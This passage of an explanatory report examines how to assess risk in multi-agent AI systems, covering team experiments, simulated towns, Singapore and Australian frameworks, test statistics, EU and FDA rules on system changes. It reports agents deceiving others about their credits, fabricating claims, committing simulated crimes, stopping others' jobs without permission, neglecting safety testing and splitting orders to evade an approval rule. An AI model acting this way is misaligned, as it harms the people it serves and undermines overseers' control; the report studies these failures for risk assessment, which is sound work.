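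When all nine chose A, the group completed six jobs and left B idle. With a suitable split, it would have completed eight. Even if each agent had chosen at random, with an 81% chance of picking A, the group would have averaged 7.29. Each agent had drawn a sensible conclusion from the new evidence, but nothing made any of them act differently from the rest. Someone who knows that the agents are identical can predict this kind of failure fairly easily, but it is much harder for a firm that can't see which model its neighbours are using.

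### Teams of agents with one task

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent's behaviour is a good guide to a team's. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers made the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

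One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The two goals were therefore incompatible, and the experiment measured how the agents chose between them. Each combination of model and set-up ran about 30 times.

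Teams made less safe choices than single agents, but the size of the gap varied widely by model and task. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. An assessor who knew how each model behaved alone, and how its team did on one task, would still have made a poor forecast of the team's results on the other.

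Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. The evidence was weaker for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Another language model classified the behaviours by reading the agents' transcripts.

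Some obvious remedies, such as a group chat or having agents review one another's work, did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the program. It brought the sepsis teams back to roughly the level of a single agent. So the outcome depended heavily on how the team was organised, which a test of the model alone can't cover. The study tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

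### Agents that serve different people

In those teams, every agent worked for the same client. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each serve a different person but have to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared these teams with a coordinator, one agent that handled everyone's requests. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen series.

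In the computing scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers had more work than their shared overnight budget could cover. Coordinators running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, and teams running on it achieved 30%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. In larger teams, most agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission. To predict what its own agent would do in such a team, a firm would need to know the team's size and which models the other agents used.

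A setting with group food orders and travel bookings shows how timing can affect the result. One user in each group had a particular request, sometimes for safety reasons, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The agent that placed the final order had been sent this request in at least 94% of cases. But it often placed the order before reading its messages, so the request was in its working context only 47% to 67% of the time. Agents also made claims about people that their information didn't support, in more than half of the episodes with Claude teams. Paliskara and colleagues could not establish whether these fabrications caused the poor results.

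When rerun with nothing changed, 45.5% of failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded. A single successful test would therefore be weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. A software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%. Putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference here, although a team lead had helped considerably in the computing scenarios.

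More communication didn't always help either. In the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams whose agents couldn't message one another booked 81.0% of urgent patients, while teams whose agents could booked 69.5%. Both kinds of team could read shared patient notes. With better instructions about urgent bookings, the messaging teams reached 95.3%, overtaking the coordinator's 84.3%. The title *Worse Together* therefore fits the unmodified teams, but groups don't always perform worse.

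### Emergence's simulated worlds

The longest of these experiments, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ran for 15 days. It placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns with a library, a police station and a town hall where they could vote on new rules. The agents had to obtain energy to survive. They had more than 120 software tools, including tools for theft, assault and arson, although the rules prohibited all three. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions.

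| Model | Survivors in its own town | Crimes in its own town | Share of actions that broke the rules, own town | Share in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The crime totals come from Emergence AI's own account, *Emergence World*, and the other figures come from the paper by Akkil and colleagues. Three agents survived in the mixed town. The company reports 352 crimes there, but the paper's breakdown adds up to 237.

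Emergence has highlighted the Claude agents, which broke no rules in their own town but broke some in a town shared with agents built on other models. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told the business news site Verdict that such agents "became less predictable when interacting with agents built on other models". The numbers support a weaker version of this claim. The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed 3 violations in 8,168 actions, and one agent committed all three. The largest change was among the Grok agents, which broke the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town as they had among themselves. Tests of a model among its own copies were therefore a poor guide to its behaviour among other models, where it could break the rules more or less often.

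The Claude town also shows that a forecast of good behavior can be right or wrong depending on what the assessor measures. The town had no crimes, but it had the most confirmed deception of any town. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had run out of credits and needed help when the town's ledger showed that it still had some.

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times. The exact numbers varied, but each town's general outcome was consistent, and the towns had begun to diverge within the first week. This suggests that operators could learn something useful from a long trial or from early monitoring. However, the published figures come from one representative run per town, and the study used the companies' cheaper models rather than their best ones. Emergence also sells systems for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models need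 such controls. In an interview with Verdict's Shivam Mishra, Nitta described the work as early research and acknowledged that instructions, memory and tools also affect the outcome.

### How far simulations apply to real deployments

The failure rates in these studies probably don't apply to real deployments. The researchers created the conditions for failure by setting incompatible goals, making resources scarce or providing a tool for arson. A real clinic might have a receptionist who notices an unbooked patient, and a real ordering service might block checkout until an agent has read its messages. But a real system may include agents whose owners are unknown or malicious, and it may run for years. So it is hard to say whether the simulations overestimate or underestimate the danger.

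The mechanisms are more likely to carry over. An agent that acts before it reads its messages can do so on any platform that delivers messages in the same way. Feedback between algorithms has caused losses outside the laboratory, including in the 2010 Flash Crash on American stock markets, and the booksellers' spiral happened on a real website. Paliskara and colleagues also cite recent incidents with language-model agents, including one in which a group of agents hijacked a public wiki. These cases show that such failures happen, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many similar systems ran without incident.

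Hammond and colleagues recommend comparing simulations with the deployments they are meant to represent, which would give better evidence. Cost and limited access make this difficult. One run through the 74 scenarios that Paliskara's team plans to publish uses about 3.4 billion tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with a team of Opus 5 agents, more than most researchers can afford. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that no framework requires or enables AI laboratories to test how their agents behave with those of other laboratories. Most safety evaluations still take place inside a single company, without other companies' agents.

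### The level at which behaviour is predictable

A group can be easier to predict than its members. Daniel Trusilo, who helped to assess the four rescue robots, discusses drone swarms in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, a series on military uses of AI. Trusilo argues that emergent behaviour could make each drone less predictable but the swarm as a whole more reliable. For example, if drones can divide up a search area among themselves and take over from any that fail, nobody can predict where a particular drone will be in ten minutes, but the swarm is more likely to finish the search. In combat, it can be an advantage that individual drones are unpredictable, because this makes the swarm harder to defend against.

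Opponents can therefore say that swarms fail a predictability requirement, and supporters can say that swarms are unusually dependable. Trusilo thinks both positions are valid, depending on the level of assessment. So a requirement for "predictable behaviour" is incomplete unless it states whether it applies to the drone or the swarm, and how much predictability is enough. Trusilo provides no measurements, so the claim is about what swarms could do, not how existing ones perform.

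Suppose each of 100 drones has a 90% chance of completing its part of a mission, and their failures are independent. Between 84 and 96 drones will succeed in about 97% of missions, so a commander can plan for that range without knowing which drones will fail. But if all the drones run the same software and fail under the same conditions, then in the worst case all 100 would fail together in one mission out of ten. A group's reliability therefore depends on how independently its members fail, and a swarm of identical drones may be less safe than its average success rate suggests.

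The right level of prediction also depends on who could be harmed. A rescue coordinator mainly needs to know that the swarm will search the whole area, but a person underneath needs to know that the drone overhead won't hit them, and they can't judge that from the swarm's success rate. An assessment can set both requirements, for instance that the swarm completes 95% of its searches and that no drone flies within five metres of a person. Engineers could test the first by running many missions. For the second, they could build a distance limit into each drone without having to predict its route.

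## Assessing risk when behaviour cannot be predicted

Engineers can limit how close a drone flies to people without predicting its route, and a firm can limit its losses from refunds without predicting what its agents will do. If the payment system caps refunds at 5,000 euros a day, the firm can't lose more than that per day to bad refunds, however often its agents fail. The cap doesn't protect customers whose refunds the agents wrongly cancel. They would need a separate rule, for example that only an employee can withdraw an accepted offer.

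Assessors who can't confidently estimate the likelihood of harm can still reduce its severity. They can also introduce a system slowly, so that they gather evidence about the likelihood of harm before the system can do much damage. Recent guidance from Singapore and Australia relies heavily on both approaches, although both countries' guidance still includes some consideration of likelihood.

### Singapore's risk factors

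IMDA's framework has four parts: assessing and limiting risks before deployment, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. Version 1.5, from May 2026, lists factors that raise the impact or likelihood of a failure.

| Factors that affect impact | Factors that affect likelihood |
|---|---|
| How much error the field of use can tolerate | How much the agent decides for itself |
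| Access to sensitive data | Complexity of the task |
| Access to external systems, which the agent could disrupt or leak data to | Exposure to external systems, which could be a source of attacks |
| Scope of actions, such as reading data or also changing it | Whether an outside party provides or operates the agent |
| Reversibility of actions | Complexity of the whole system |

Most of the impact factors depend on the agent's permissions, which the firm sets and can look up. Assessors can observe the likelihood factors too, but can't easily turn them into a probability. The list can help a firm decide which of two designs is riskier, but it gives no failure rate for either.

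Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. IMDA gives scheduling a meeting as an example of a reversible action, since the agent can reschedule it, whereas an agent can't take back an email to someone outside the firm. IMDA adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates further obligations, such as a contract. The refund agents can cancel a payment quickly, but by then the customer has ordered another washing machine. An assessor should therefore ask whether the people affected can get back to where they were, as well as whether the firm can restore its database.

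System complexity, a factor added in version 1.5, covers systems with several agents that make decisions together, hand work to one another or form feedback loops. It is the most relevant factor for multi-agent systems, but it is vague. The two Amazon booksellers' system was simple by most measures, since each seller just multiplied the other's price by a fixed number, yet it priced a textbook at $23.7 million. Looking for feedback loops may therefore be more useful than counting agents.

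IMDA advises giving each agent only the access it needs, having it follow a standard procedure where one exists, and containing it so that a failure can't spread far. In one of its case studies, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which records the agent can use and the most it can transfer in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The agent works with reference numbers and never receives salaries or bank details, so it can't leak them.

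These limits can be set without predicting what the agent will do, but someone still has to choose the right ones. For example, a ceiling on the total transfer would not, by itself, catch an error that overpaid one employee and underpaid another. IMDA accepts that some risk always remains and leaves each organisation to decide whether it is tolerable.

### Sorting tasks by the cost of a mistake

Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company in another of IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to handle its internal IT support requests. Before launch, the company scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

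About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier because mistakes would be minor and fully reversible. The agent proposes a solution, the employee who made the request confirms it, and no engineer is involved. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, mistakes would be moderately serious and only partly reversible. The agent diagnoses the problem and suggests a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes and software releases.

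Out of every 1,000 requests, the agent settles 600 without an engineer, prepares 300 for approval and leaves 100 alone. Dayos didn't need to know the agent's error rate to sort them, but the rate still affects how many mistakes the agent makes. If it got 2% of those 600 lowest-tier requests wrong, it would make 12 mistakes, and an auditor who checked one case in ten would expect to find about one of them. That may be acceptable if each mistake does little harm and the affected employee is likely to complain.

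The scheme has some weak points. The lowest tier includes requests for access to systems, and although an engineer can withdraw access later, the employee may already have read confidential files. The agent also classifies each request itself, so it could treat a security change as routine. An audit might find the mistake up to two weeks later, whereas denying the agent permission to make security changes would prevent the change. The scheme also scores each type of request separately. A password reset and a request for access may each be routine, but together they could let an intruder in.

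Dayos says the agent saves it $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study contains no error rates, and Dayos sells the platform it built the agent on. The case study therefore illustrates the method well but is weak evidence that the method is safe.

### Gathering evidence in stages

Assessors can choose limits more easily if they know how groups of agents tend to fail. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes six failure modes for language-model agents that a single organisation controls. It illustrates each with an invented case.

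- **Cascading reliability failures:** One agent's error passes down a chain. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and other agents buy materials and book trucks for ten times the real demand.
- **Communication failures:** Agents understand a message differently. An agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. Another agent tells the public that power is back to normal, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.
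- **Monoculture collapse:** Agents built on the same model share its blind spots. Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new type of fraud.
- **Conformity bias:** Agents reinforce one another's errors as they talk. A panel of agents adopts the first speaker's enthusiasm for social media and ignores better ways to reach customers.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** Agents don't take account of what others know or will do. One orders a large stock of games consoles while another raises the price by 250%, so few people buy them.
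- **Mixed motives:** Agents with different targets work against each other. One agent, told to keep products in stock, splits its orders into purchases of $9,999 because another agent has introduced an approval rule for orders above $10,000.

The last case also shows how a limit can fail. The approval rule applied to each order, so the agent could avoid it by placing smaller orders. A limit on total weekly spending would have worked no matter how the agent divided its purchases.

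Reid and colleagues argue that testing before deployment can't justify confident claims about how a multi-agent system will behave. They recommend four stages, each with more exposure to real consequences than the last. Testers begin with simplified simulations, then move to a sandbox, which is a realistic but isolated copy of the working environment. Next, they run a small pilot with real users and extra supervision. The last stage is full deployment, with monitoring for known failures and ways to discover new ones. If the results of one stage conflict with those of an earlier stage, testers should find out why before continuing.

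Red teaming and baselines can also help at more than one stage. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, for example by giving agents contradictory goals or adding an agent that malfunctions. Baselines are points of comparison, such as a single agent, a human team or the system's own performance at launch. A 4% failure rate could be a reason to abandon a system if a single agent fails 1% of the time, or to adopt it if experienced staff fail 8% of the time.

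To study the misread chart, for instance, a red team could plant the wrong figure in the sandbox and measure how much money the other agents commit because of it. Reid and colleagues also suggest timing how long a manager takes to trace the problem to its source. Such a test shows how large the loss is and how likely it is to be caught early, even if nobody knows how often the forecasting agent misreads charts.

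Staged testing works best for harms that show up early and on a small scale. A pilot usually has more human supervision than the final system, and Reid and colleagues warn that this can hide coordination problems. The pilot may also have too few agents to reveal problems that appear only in large groups. Twenty agents that all choose the same supplier may cause no trouble, while 2,000 could exhaust its stock. Testers can look for such thresholds by adding agents to a simulation, but the simulation may not be realistic enough to locate them.

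### How far an organisation's control reaches

All of this assumes that one organisation can test and change every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, does not make that assumption. It sorts deployments into three tiers according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs all the agents, as the refund firm does. It can set their goals and permissions, control how they communicate, and return them to an earlier saved state after a failure. Reid and colleagues particularly recommend having agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on as a sentence, and a booking agent assumes that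 the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty field for the departure airport would have made the booking agent stop and ask, and the form's designer would not have had to predict which wrong assumption the agent would make.

Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, and agree to follow its rules. Each organisation controls its own agents and can decide whether to take part, but has no direct control over the others. Protection against a badly behaved agent therefore depends on the rules and on whether someone enforces them.

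In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority. An organisation can restrict what its own agent does, check what that agent receives from unknown agents, or keep it out of these environments. Other protections, such as a reliable way to identify an unknown agent, require standards and infrastructure that many organisations share.

Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a higher tier by choosing to operate there, but they also warn that a customer or supplier may start using an agent without the organisation's knowledge. The refund firm might assess a system of two agents that talks to people, and later find that some of those people have sent agents to complain for them. A customer's agent could try hundreds of versions of a complaint to see which gets the largest refund. The firm's assessment would then be out of date even though the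 firm had changed nothing.

The tier also affects recovery after a failure. Reid and colleagues distinguish controls that prevent failures from those that detect a failure and limit its consequences. The second kind is especially useful when nobody can list all the causes in advance. A firm that saves the state of its agents every hour can undo an hour of bad decisions without knowing why they happened. But if its agents made agreements with another firm's agents during that hour, it can restore only its own agents.

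### What a clean test record proves

At any tier, a firm can try to show that its system is safe by testing it many times. Suppose the refund agents deal with 300 test complaints and never fail. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the firm runs 300 trials without a failure, it can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, because a system with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives approximately the same upper limit. To show that failures occur at most once in 10,000 complaints, the firm would need about 30,000 clean trials. If it handles 20,000 complaints a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 200 failures a month.

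The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the firm ran ten complaints 30 times each, and the outcome depended entirely on the complaint, it would have ten independent trials instead of 300, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%.

Adaptation causes a further problem, because the result applies to the system as it was tested. If the support agent's memory changes its behaviour, the firm has to decide whether the earlier trials still count. With only 50 clean trials since the last important change, the upper limit is about 6%. An agent that changes after every conversation might never complete 300 trials in the same state. Other agents can cause the same problem, since the refund agents may fail more often once customers' agents learn how they respond.

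In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues suggest a safety factor to allow for the difference between simulations and real use. An assessor multiplies the failure rate in the simulation by a factor that is larger when the simulation is less trustworthy, though choosing the factor still takes judgement. A rate of 2% and a factor of 3 would give an estimate of 6%. If the simulation produced no failures, the estimate is zero whatever the factor, so it is safer to multiply the upper confidence limit on the failure rate. For 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about 1%, and a factor of 3 raises the estimate to about 3%.

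Ordinary simulations can miss rare failures, so risk assessments should include adversarial tests to look for them. These tests are good at finding failures but can't show how common they are, because testers choose the cases for their difficulty.

#### Chains of agents

A task with five steps that are each 99% reliable should succeed about 95% of the time, by the same multiplication as for the ten-agent chain. This figure doesn't depend much on whether failures are independent. Even if no two steps ever failed on the same task, the success rate would be 95%, and any overlap between failures would raise it.

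The weaker assumption is that each step stays 99% reliable when the agents work together. Testers usually measure an agent's reliability with good inputs, but in a chain its inputs come from other agents. If the last four agents were 95% reliable with the inputs they received, the success rate would fall to about 81%. There is some evidence that agents handle bad inputs poorly. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan in the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the earlier errors.

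#### Checkers that make the same mistakes

As with the agents that write and review code, a second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed. If each checker misses 10% of errors and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. But if the second checker misses half of the errors the first one missed, 5% get through.

Using models from different companies may help less than a firm expects. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated. The 60% figure covers only cases where both models were wrong, so an assessor can't use it in the calculation as the probability that both will be wrong.

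A firm can measure directly how often two checkers miss the same errors. It could plant 200 known errors in its agents' work and count how many each checker misses and how many both miss. If each missed 20 and their misses were independent, both would miss about 2 errors, or 1%. If both actually missed 12, the rate would be 6%. The firm would have to repeat the test as its agents changed, because an agent that learns from accepted work may come to make the kinds of errors that its checkers overlook.

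### What expert ratings can support

No firm can run repeated trials of a worldwide failure among agents, so any estimate of that risk relies heavily on expert judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected such judgements from 272 experts in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers in later rounds after reading one another's reasons.

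The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, including multi-agent risk, which covered conflict, collusion and cascading failures. They rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

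Experts gave multi-agent risk an average chance of between about 5% and 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even though it was not among the five risks they rated most severe on average or the five they most often named as a top concern. This estimate assumed that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The corresponding estimate for dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, was 12%.

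The experts' comments suggest that multi-agent risk is hard to separate from other risks. One described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". Another feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to switch them off. Some experts might have counted damage from a cyberattack by cooperating agents under cyberattacks, in which case the multi-agent rating would understate the harm that interaction between agents could cause.

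The ratings may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that the participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their colleagues. In earlier research on long-range forecasting, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters did. The study described efforts to reduce the risks only briefly, so the participants may have imagined quite different efforts. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

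These ratings can help a government or research funder decide which risks deserve attention. They are also reasonable evidence that many specialists take multi-agent risk seriously. But an assessor can't use them to estimate how likely a particular system is to cause harm. A 5% chance of a global catastrophe, for example, is no guide to how often two refund agents will disappoint a customer. The study also didn't cover which safeguards would work, so a firm can't use the ratings to decide whether to spend money on limits, tests or extra staff.

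### Precaution and its costs

The argument for strict limits is strongest when the likelihood of harm is unknown and the harm would be severe or permanent, because a firm can relax its limits later but may not be able to undo the harm. If the firm's assessors can't describe what an agent might do with a permission, they have a good reason to withhold it.

The main objection is that tight limits can remove the reason for using a general-purpose agent. Such an agent is valuable partly because it can find solutions its designers didn't think of, which a list of approved actions would exclude. Reid and colleagues accept this trade-off in their 2026 report. When they consulted Australian industry and other practitioners, they found that agents dealing with the public mostly had narrow jobs, such as answering questions from a handbook, and that often only one agent was active at a time. They were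 not yet sure what a flexible, highly autonomous agent could usefully do in that setting.

A supporter of precaution could take this as evidence that firms get most of the benefit from narrow agents. A critic could reply that firms haven't found the benefits of autonomy because they haven't allowed it. The consultations don't show who is right, since the firms chose narrow agents partly to protect their reputations and satisfy regulators.

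Limits can also harm people directly. A customer with a valid claim for 400 euros won't receive the full amount if the agent can't pay more than 200 and no employee is available. An assessment that includes only harm from the agent's actions would miss the harm caused by restricting them.

Some limits restrict an agent's flexibility much less than others. A fixed script for every complaint leaves the support agent little room to solve problems, whereas a daily budget would let it offer a repair, a voucher or the loan of a washing machine, including in combinations nobody had planned. Limits on outcomes therefore seem preferable to limits on methods wherever a firm can measure the outcome it wants to avoid. Deception and loss of dignity are harder to limit this way because they have no equivalent of a spending cap. Harm that comes from many firms at once is also hard to limit. A firm can cap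 the prices its own agent sets, but a cap across the whole market would require the kind of coordination that competition law exists to prevent.

Firms can also apply different limits in different settings. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's framework, gives its 26 internal agents access to as much company information as possible. Its first public-facing agent uses selected data, and employees check outsiders' messages before the agent receives them. The company expects to drop this check as the agent becomes safer and more reliable.

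A firm needs evidence to relax a limit safely, but the limit itself may prevent it from collecting that evidence. Dayos plans to reconsider its ban on the riskiest IT tasks as safeguards improve, but an agent that never does those tasks builds up no record on them. Dayos could let the agent draft a response to each task without the ability to carry it out, and compare the drafts with what the engineers did. This would work fairly well for a single agent, but it would be less informative for a pricing agent, because rivals can't react to a price that it never publishes.

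IMDA leaves it to the organisation that deploys the agents to decide how much risk is acceptable. That organisation usually gains the most from giving the agents more freedom, while customers bear part of the risk. The refund firm could take on more of that risk by promising to honour every offer its agents make, even one that exceeds their limits. It would then have a financial reason to set those limits carefully.

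## Keeping an assessment valid when the system changes

If the refund firm assessed its two agents in January, at least six kinds of change could make the assessment wrong by June. The firm would make only some of these changes itself.

| Change | Who makes it | How the firm could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The firm | From its own release records |
| Update to the language model | The model's supplier | From a notice, or a shift in test results |
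| Accumulated memory | The agent, as it works | By comparing its stored notes with an earlier copy |
| New tool | The firm, or an agent that can connect itself to tools | From the log of permissions |
| New kind of user | Customers | From a change in the mix of complaints |
| Change in someone else's agent | Another organisation | Perhaps only from a change in results |

### Substantial modification in EU law

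A high-risk AI system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on the EU market, to check that it meets the AI Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The law treats the modified system as a new one, so it needs a new assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that providers may also have to wait for new certificates.

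A deployer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. The draft also says that many high-risk systems on the market before a cut-off date are exempt from the EU AI Act until their design changes significantly. This gives their owners a reason to keep old designs unchanged.

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, works through some cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification. It is less clear what happens if the retailer only retrains the system on the past year's applications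 or adjusts the scoring weights on the vendor's settings page. The vendor might also replace the language model with a newer version. Any of these three changes could affect who gets an interview.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the outset and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes this as defining an "envelope" of allowed updates and expected shifts in performance. For example, the vendor of the hiring system could plan to retrain it monthly on the same kind of data, provided that shortlisting rates for men and women stay within three percentage points of each other. If one month's retraining produced a five-point gap, the exception would no longer apply.

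Providers therefore have a reason to plan for as many changes as they can. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice, because it determines how much reassessment is needed later and who must do it. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the company that sets the limits also approves them. The authorities could dispute a vague entry such as "periodic model improvements", but probably only after the system was in use.

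Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime, following a written plan, to check that the systems still comply. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the documentation duties into questions, such as how the plan detects data drift or new risks, and how the provider distinguishes relevant changes from minor ones. But a provider can analyse only the data that it collects or that deployers send it, and this data might not show what another company's agent was doing.

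### The Commission's position on agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate category under the Act and that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them. The Commission calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary". The general part of its draft guidelines leaves the details of who becomes a provider to separate guidelines, and CERRE reported in June 2026 that the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

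It is unclear how the EU AI Act treats changes that an agent makes to its own behaviour. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that the draft technical standards, as of January 2026, did not cover agents that delegate to other agents, memory that shifts an agent's behaviour from what its provider assessed, or tools that an agent finds for itself. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This is a legal argument, not a ruling, but it suggests that providers should at least record what their agents remember and which tools they use.

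General-purpose agents usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change against. In CERRE's example, an agent connected to an organisation's internal systems might begin contributing to a high-risk activity without anyone having decided to use it that way.

### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a plan for future changes to a medical device at the same time as the device itself. If a later change follows this "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer doesn't need to make a new submission. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise these plans in December 2022. The agency finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

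One of CERRE's cases, which concerns EU law, includes software that estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of surgery. As an illustration, suppose that an American manufacturer wanted a plan for similar software. The details below are invented.

The first part of the plan describes the modifications. The manufacturer wants to retrain the software once a year on data from more recent patients. It has to describe each modification in enough detail to test it, and state whether the modification will be automatic and whether every hospital will receive the same version.

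The second part is the modification protocol, which covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the procedure for updates. The manufacturer sets aside data from 5,000 patients for testing and never trains the software on it. A new version must identify at least as many high-risk patients as the authorised one, and its detection rate must not fall by more than two percentage points in any age group. If it passes, hospitals receive a notice and new instructions before the update.

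The third part is an impact assessment. The manufacturer compares the modified device with the original and sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. It also considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

Suppose the first retrained version raises the detection rate from 84% to 87%, with no age group losing more than one point. The manufacturer can release it. The next version reaches 88% overall but loses five points among patients under 40, so it fails the protocol and the manufacturer keeps the previous version. If the manufacturer then decides to adapt the software for children, it needs a new submission because the plan doesn't include that change.

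The main advantage of this approach over the EU's exception is that the regulator reviews the limits before anyone relies on them. The drawback is that the manufacturer must know quite precisely what it will want to change. That is realistic for annual retraining, but much less so for an agent that might rewrite any of its instructions at any time.

### Testing an agent's changes to itself

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) proposes a way to control agents that rewrite themselves. The agent may change its instructions, its use of tools and the way it combines them, but not the underlying model. Each proposed change must pass an automatic gate, which records the decision before the change takes effect.

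Akhtyamov tested the gate in a simulation of a lender's compliance checks, in which the system flagged customers whose owners might pose a legal risk. When the rules changed, for instance by raising the ownership threshold from 25% to 40%, the old system began flagging too many customers. The gate tested each proposed fix on past cases, relabelled under the new rule. It accepted a fix only if it reduced the type of error it was meant to correct by a statistically significant amount and turned no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers into wrong ones.

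In 90 runs, the gate accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the 144 increased errors on a separate set of past cases. Akhtyamov also ran the system with a simpler check that accepted any change that reduced the number of visible errors. That version let through 309 harmful changes. In 49 of the 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged.

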